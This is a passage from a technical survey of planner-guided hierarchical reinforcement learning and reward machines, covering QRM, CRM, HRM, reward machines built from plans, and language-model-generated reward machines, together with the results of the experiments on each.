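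*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with AI Planning Models* (Lee, Katz and colleagues, 2022) addresses accidents like the one with the wood. It penalizes a skill for changing facts that its planning action should leave alone, and it uses neural networks in place of tables. In gridworlds with four and nine rooms, its planner-guided learner was the only one to make steady progress. The learning algorithm also mattered, since a planner-guided version with a different algorithm made no notable progress even on a simpler task with one key and one door. *Recover, Discover, Plan* (Li, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) goes further by having a robot revise its symbolic model. When a plan fails, the robot learns a skill for recovering and then updates the model so that the planner can avoid the failure next time. It succeeded on an average of 70% of new tasks in four simulated worlds.

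Other researchers have tried to reduce the loss of quality that comes from training each skill separately. Zabounidis and colleagues let rewards from later skills influence earlier ones, so that an agent collecting iron, for example, learns not to end up in poor health beside an enemy. In the full version of Craftax, their agent reached the Gnomish Mines, an area that earlier methods never reached, in 9.1% of runs.

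*SLAP* (Liu, Li and Eysenbach, 2025) reports the widest gap between a planner-guided learner and ordinary ones. It starts with hand-programmed skills for a robot arm, such as picking and placing, and uses reinforcement learning to find shortcuts between planning states. In one task, the arm learned to slap a tower of blocks aside instead of unstacking it. In three simulated robot-arm tasks, the method succeeded in every test, while ordinary reinforcement learning and hierarchical learners with the same hand-programmed skills never succeeded. A planner using only those skills also succeeded every time, but the learned shortcuts cut the number of steps by 53% to 73%.

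## How the method relates to reward machines

In both 2019 versions of the method, Illanes and colleagues train the agent with a reward machine built from the plan rather than directly on the user's goal. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that changes state in response to high-level events, so the reward can depend on what happened earlier.

Toro Icarte and colleagues defined it in 2018 as a tuple ⟨U, u₀, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩. U is a finite set of machine states, and u₀ is the initial one. After every move in the environment, the labelling function gives the events that are true in the new low-level state. From these events and the current machine state, δᵤ gives the next machine state, and δᵣ gives the reward for the change. (In the general definition δᵣ gives a whole reward function. In a simple reward machine it gives a number, and all the machines built from plans are simple.)

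Their paper includes a five-state machine, written by hand, for the errand of delivering coffee and mail:

| Machine state | Events that change it |
|---|---|
| u₀: nothing collected | coffee → u₁, mail → u₂ |
| u₁: coffee collected | mail → u₃ |
| u₂: mail collected | coffee → u₃ |
| u₃: both collected | office → u₄, with a reward of 1 |
| u₄: finished | none |

Any other event leaves the machine in the same state and gives no reward. In this version of OfficeWorld, the low-level state does not include what the robot carries. A robot that enters the office with coffee and mail is therefore in the same low-level state as one that enters with nothing, and no reward function of that state alone could give them different rewards. The machine state supplies the missing information, so the agent's policy has to depend on both the low-level state and the machine state.

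### Learning every stage at once

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed an algorithm for this structure, Q-learning for reward machines (QRM). It keeps a separate Q-function for each machine state, and every move in the environment updates all of them. For a move a from s to s′, QRM works out, for each machine state uⱼ, which state uₖ the machine would have entered from there and what reward r it would have given. It then corrects one entry:

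qⱼ(s, a) ← qⱼ(s, a) + α · [ r + γ · max_a′ qₖ(s′, a′) − qⱼ(s, a) ]

Suppose a robot carrying nothing steps into the office. The machine stays in u₀, so an ordinary Q-learner learns only that this move earned nothing. QRM also computes that the same move in u₃ would have earned 1 and finished the errand. With α = 1, the value used in the grid experiments, the entry for that move in q₃ immediately rises to 1, even if the robot has never held coffee and mail together.

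Because each QRM update uses the Q-function of the reward machine's next state, the value of a pickup includes the rest of the trip. In the earlier example of a robot delivering only coffee, the whole trip takes 18 moves using the nearer coffee machine and 12 using the other. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 on delivery, the first route is worth 0.9¹⁷, about 0.17, and the second 0.9¹¹, about 0.31, so QRM learns to take the second.

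QRM converges to an optimal policy in the limit when it stores its estimates in tables. The imagined updates are as reliable as the real ones because the machine state doesn't affect where a move takes the robot. In OfficeWorld, QRM learned four tasks optimally within 50,000 steps. Learners that used options settled on worse policies, and plain Q-learning had not found optimal ones by then. The guarantee doesn't hold with neural networks, but a version of QRM that used them still outperformed the methods it was compared with in a continuous world of moving balls.

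Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues later simplified QRM in *Reward Machines* (2020). Their version, CRM (counterfactual experiences for reward machines), has a single Q-function that takes the machine state as an input, and after each move it gives the learner one experience per machine state. CRM and QRM behave identically when the Q-values are stored in tables. With neural networks, CRM needs one network instead of one per machine state, and it performed slightly better than QRM.

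### Building the machine from a plan

The 2018 paper used hand-written reward machines. In 2019, Illanes and colleagues derived them from plans. A sequential plan becomes a chain of machine states. The machine moves to the next state each time it reads the event linked to the next action, and gives a reward of 1 at the end of the chain.

For a partial-order plan, the reward machine has one state for each subset of the plan's actions, representing the actions completed so far. If the plan allows action a to come next, the event linked to a moves the machine from the subset u to u ∪ {a}. The machine gives a reward of 1 when the full set is completed.

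The 2019 model of OfficeWorld includes an action for delivering coffee and mail together, which we can call `deliver-both`. A plan for the errand then has three actions, `get-coffee`, `get-mail` and `deliver-both`, with both pickups before the delivery. Three actions have 2³ = 8 subsets, but three of these contain the delivery without both pickups, so the machine can never reach them. The other five match the five states of the handwritten machine:

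| Completed so far | Options the agent may choose |
|---|---|
| nothing | get coffee, get mail |
| `get-coffee` | get mail |
| `get-mail` | get coffee |
| `get-coffee`, `get-mail` | go to the office |
| all three | none |

The second column follows from a rule that Toro Icarte and colleagues had used in 2018 for one of their baselines. The agent may choose an option only if the event that ends it would move the machine to a new state:

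Ω(u) = { o : δᵤ(u, Pₒ) ≠ u }

Here Pₒ is the event that ends option o. At the start of the errand, the rule leaves two of the seven options.

Separate deliveries fit this construction less well. `deliver-coffee` and `deliver-mail` are linked to the same event, being at the office, and each reading of an event completes only one action, chosen arbitrarily. If the robot arrives with both items, the machine as defined counts one delivery and must read the office event again before giving the reward.

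### Why the plan-based method does not use QRM

Illanes and colleagues rejected QRM, the natural algorithm to use with a reward machine, because its policies are specific to one goal and do not transfer easily to another. In the errand, QRM's values for fetching coffee include the walk to the office that follows, so they are wrong if the next task is to fetch coffee and then visit A. An option trained only to reach coffee works in both tasks.

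HRM (hierarchical reinforcement learning for reward machines), which Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced alongside CRM, also uses options, but it learns one for each edge of the machine. The handwritten errand machine has five edges between different states, so HRM learns five options: coffee first, mail first, coffee after mail, mail after coffee, and the final walk to the office. (Edges that return to the same state would add four more, but the researchers left these out of their experiments.) The plan-based method needs only three because it uses the same coffee option whether or not the robot already has the mail. It can also reuse all three in other tasks.

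HRM's options are also more specialized. Each receives a bonus for causing its own change of machine state and a penalty for causing a different one. The coffee-first option therefore learns to avoid the mail room. If the mail is on the way, the higher-level policy has to choose the mail-first option instead.

Unlike QRM, neither method is guaranteed to find an optimal policy. Each option is trained only to reach its own subgoal, so in the example with two coffee machines, the robot goes to the nearer one even if that makes the whole task longer.

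### The 2019 experiments

Illanes and colleagues trained the options on small tasks and tested them on new ones. One learner followed a sequential plan. Another used a partial-order plan and could choose only options that advanced the reward machine. Two other learners used the same pretrained options and received rewards from a plan-based reward machine. They could choose any option at any time, so the comparison directly tests the effect of restricting that choice.

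The scores in the KR2ML paper are discounted rewards, divided by the best result that any learner achieved on the task. With γ = 0.9, a score of 0.73 is about 0.9³, which means a solution three steps longer than the best one found. The table shows how many extra steps the typical solutions took:

| Learner | OfficeWorld, after 10,000 training steps | MinecraftWorld, after 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| partial-order plan, restricted options | about 3 | 3 |
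| sequential plan | about 6 | 12 |
| unrestricted options | over 12 | at least 35; most never reached the goal |

The better unrestricted learner needed over 30,000 steps in OfficeWorld and almost 500,000 in MinecraftWorld to match the restricted one. (The paper's text gives training length in episodes, but its graphs and the RLDM version use steps, which is probably right.) The restriction therefore reduced training on a new task to between a fifth and a third of what the better unrestricted learner needed, not counting the time spent training the options.

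A third world, FarmWorld, was much harder. The agent controls its acceleration to move through a continuous two-dimensional space, and collects resources from moving animals. A cow, for example, can provide milk many times but beef only once. The learners used neural networks. Even after a million training steps, the best method's solutions were on average over 30 steps longer than the best ones found. Unrestricted learners typically took hundreds of extra steps or never reached the goal.

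Restricted options gave a shorter solution than unrestricted ones in 6,936 of 8,000 FarmWorld comparisons (86.7%). These comparisons are probably not independent. The experiment had only 40 runs per method (two maps, ten goals and two trials of each combination), so the 8,000 comparisons presumably come from testing the same learners repeatedly. The advantage is still large, but there is much less evidence for it than 8,000 independent comparisons would provide.

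The MinecraftWorld result seems at odds with the one from 2020, when a partial-order plan without monitoring did no better than unrestricted options. One likely reason is that the two versions define success differently. In the 2020 version, the robot was set back if its wood accidentally turned into a plank. In the 2019 machine, the set of completed actions can only grow, so `get-wood` still counts as done after such an accident, and the robot can earn its reward by completing the remaining events.

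### What changed in 2020

The ICAPS version rewards the agent for reaching the goal, not for completing the plan. If the agent reaches the goal another way, it earns the full reward, whereas it would have earned nothing with the 2019 machine. This also gives every method the same objective, including plain Q-learning, which has no plan.

The new reward depends only on the low-level states before and after a move, so the low-level state must record facts such as whether the robot is carrying coffee. The plan records which steps are finished. The method therefore does not need a reward machine, and Illanes and colleagues do not build one. *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines* (Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues, 2024) lists the ICAPS paper among those that generate reward machines from plans, but only the 2019 versions do this.

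The change made the learning problem larger. In the 2019 version, an option in OfficeWorld could learn one route from each cell, because the low-level state did not include the history. In the 2020 version, it had to learn the same route again for each combination of facts in the state. But the agent can now tell from its state when an accident has undone earlier work, which execution monitoring requires.

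Final-state goals are also less expressive than reward machines. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine can distinguish any histories that a finite set of regular expressions can, so it can express loops, ordered visits and constraints over time. One of their machines rewards the robot each time it completes a patrol of A, B, C and D, in that order. Another rewards a coffee delivery only if the robot has not broken a decoration on the way. A reward machine cannot count without limit, because it has finitely many states.

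A final-state goal can require that the robot has visited A and B, but not that it visited A first, unless the state records the order. A designer could add a proposition to record the order, and another to record broken decorations. This would in effect move the reward machine's memory into the environment, and the designer would have to anticipate which histories users might care about. Even then, a final-state goal could not specify an endless patrol, because the task ends when the agent reaches the goal.

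The 2019 method uses little of this extra power. Its machines have no loops, give a single reward at the end, and include no penalty for stepping on a forbidden cell.

### When one plan is not enough

Varricchione and colleagues object that any single plan may exclude the best solution. In their crafting world, based on the one from Andreas and colleagues, an agent can build a bridge from wood and iron at a factory or from wood and grass at a toolshed. If the planner chooses the iron bridge, a partial-order plan lets the agent collect the wood and iron in either order, but the agent cannot switch to grass when grass is closer. The ICAPS method also follows one plan, so the objection applies equally to it.

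Their solution is to compute all partial-order plans for the goal and combine them in one "maximally permissive" reward machine. The best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best under any single plan. It is as good as the best policy overall if the planning model is adequate, meaning that an optimal route always passes through the steps of some plan in an order that the plan allows. However, the number of plans can grow exponentially with the number of planning actions.

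Illanes et al. tested the maximally permissive reward machine on three tasks (building a bridge, collecting gold, and collecting either gold or a gem), with ten maps for each task and 10 million training steps per agent. The agents used Q-learning without options. In all three tasks, the machine led to higher rewards than single plans did, but learning took longer to converge, especially on the gold-or-gem task. On one map, the agent with all the plans reached the gem in 60 steps. An agent restricted to the rope bridge needed 63 steps to reach gold, and one restricted to the iron bridge had not learned to finish the task.

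The experiment's setup favoured the new method, since the researchers chose maps on which the best plan depends on where the agent starts. They also compared it with the pooled results of all single plans, good and bad, though a planner that took distances into account might choose one of the better plans. Even so, the result shows that more plans allow better solutions but also leave the agent more to explore.

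### Generating reward machines without a planner

Other researchers generate reward machines from experience or from ordinary language. *FORM* (2025) learns machines whose transitions use first-order logic. Varricchione and colleagues point out that earlier methods for learning reward machines learn a machine for only one task and need some successful runs, which are hard to get when rewards are rare. With a planning model, a new goal is enough to produce a new machine.

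In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) use a foundation model to generate the reward machine, the code for its labelling function and a description of each machine state, such as "pick up a blue key". They use a second model to critique the output, and a person can correct it. In a Minecraft-like 3D world, an agent with such a reward machine consistently collected a diamond, while the same agent without one made very little progress.

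Their method also addresses the transfer problem that led Illanes and colleagues to decide against QRM. It uses one policy for all machine states and gives it the description of the current state as an input, so the policy can reuse what it learned about blue keys when another task requires one. An agent trained on two tasks solved a third with similar subgoals without further training. But the policy may account for later steps less well than QRM does, because two tasks can share a state description and differ in what comes next.

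Parac, Ardon and colleagues (2026), in *RM-VLM*, also remove the need for handwritten labelling code. A language model writes the machine, and a vision-language model determines from images which propositions are true. In 114 of 120 attempts, the language model wrote a machine equivalent to the experts' version, and the other six machines were malformed. When the researchers supplied the propositions, all 120 were correct. However, the agents trained with machines written by experts, so the success rates do not measure the whole process from description to behaviour.

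Labelling caused more trouble because the vision-language model makes mistakes. The agent therefore keeps a probability for each machine state instead of assuming that it knows the current one. This worked well on most of the twelve tasks, and the method beat others that used a vision-language model to judge the whole task. The exception was a task in which a robot arm had to close a drawer and a window and then lock both. The agent succeeded in 53% of trials, compared with 97% with correct labels, because the model was poor at recognizing when the drawer and window were closed.
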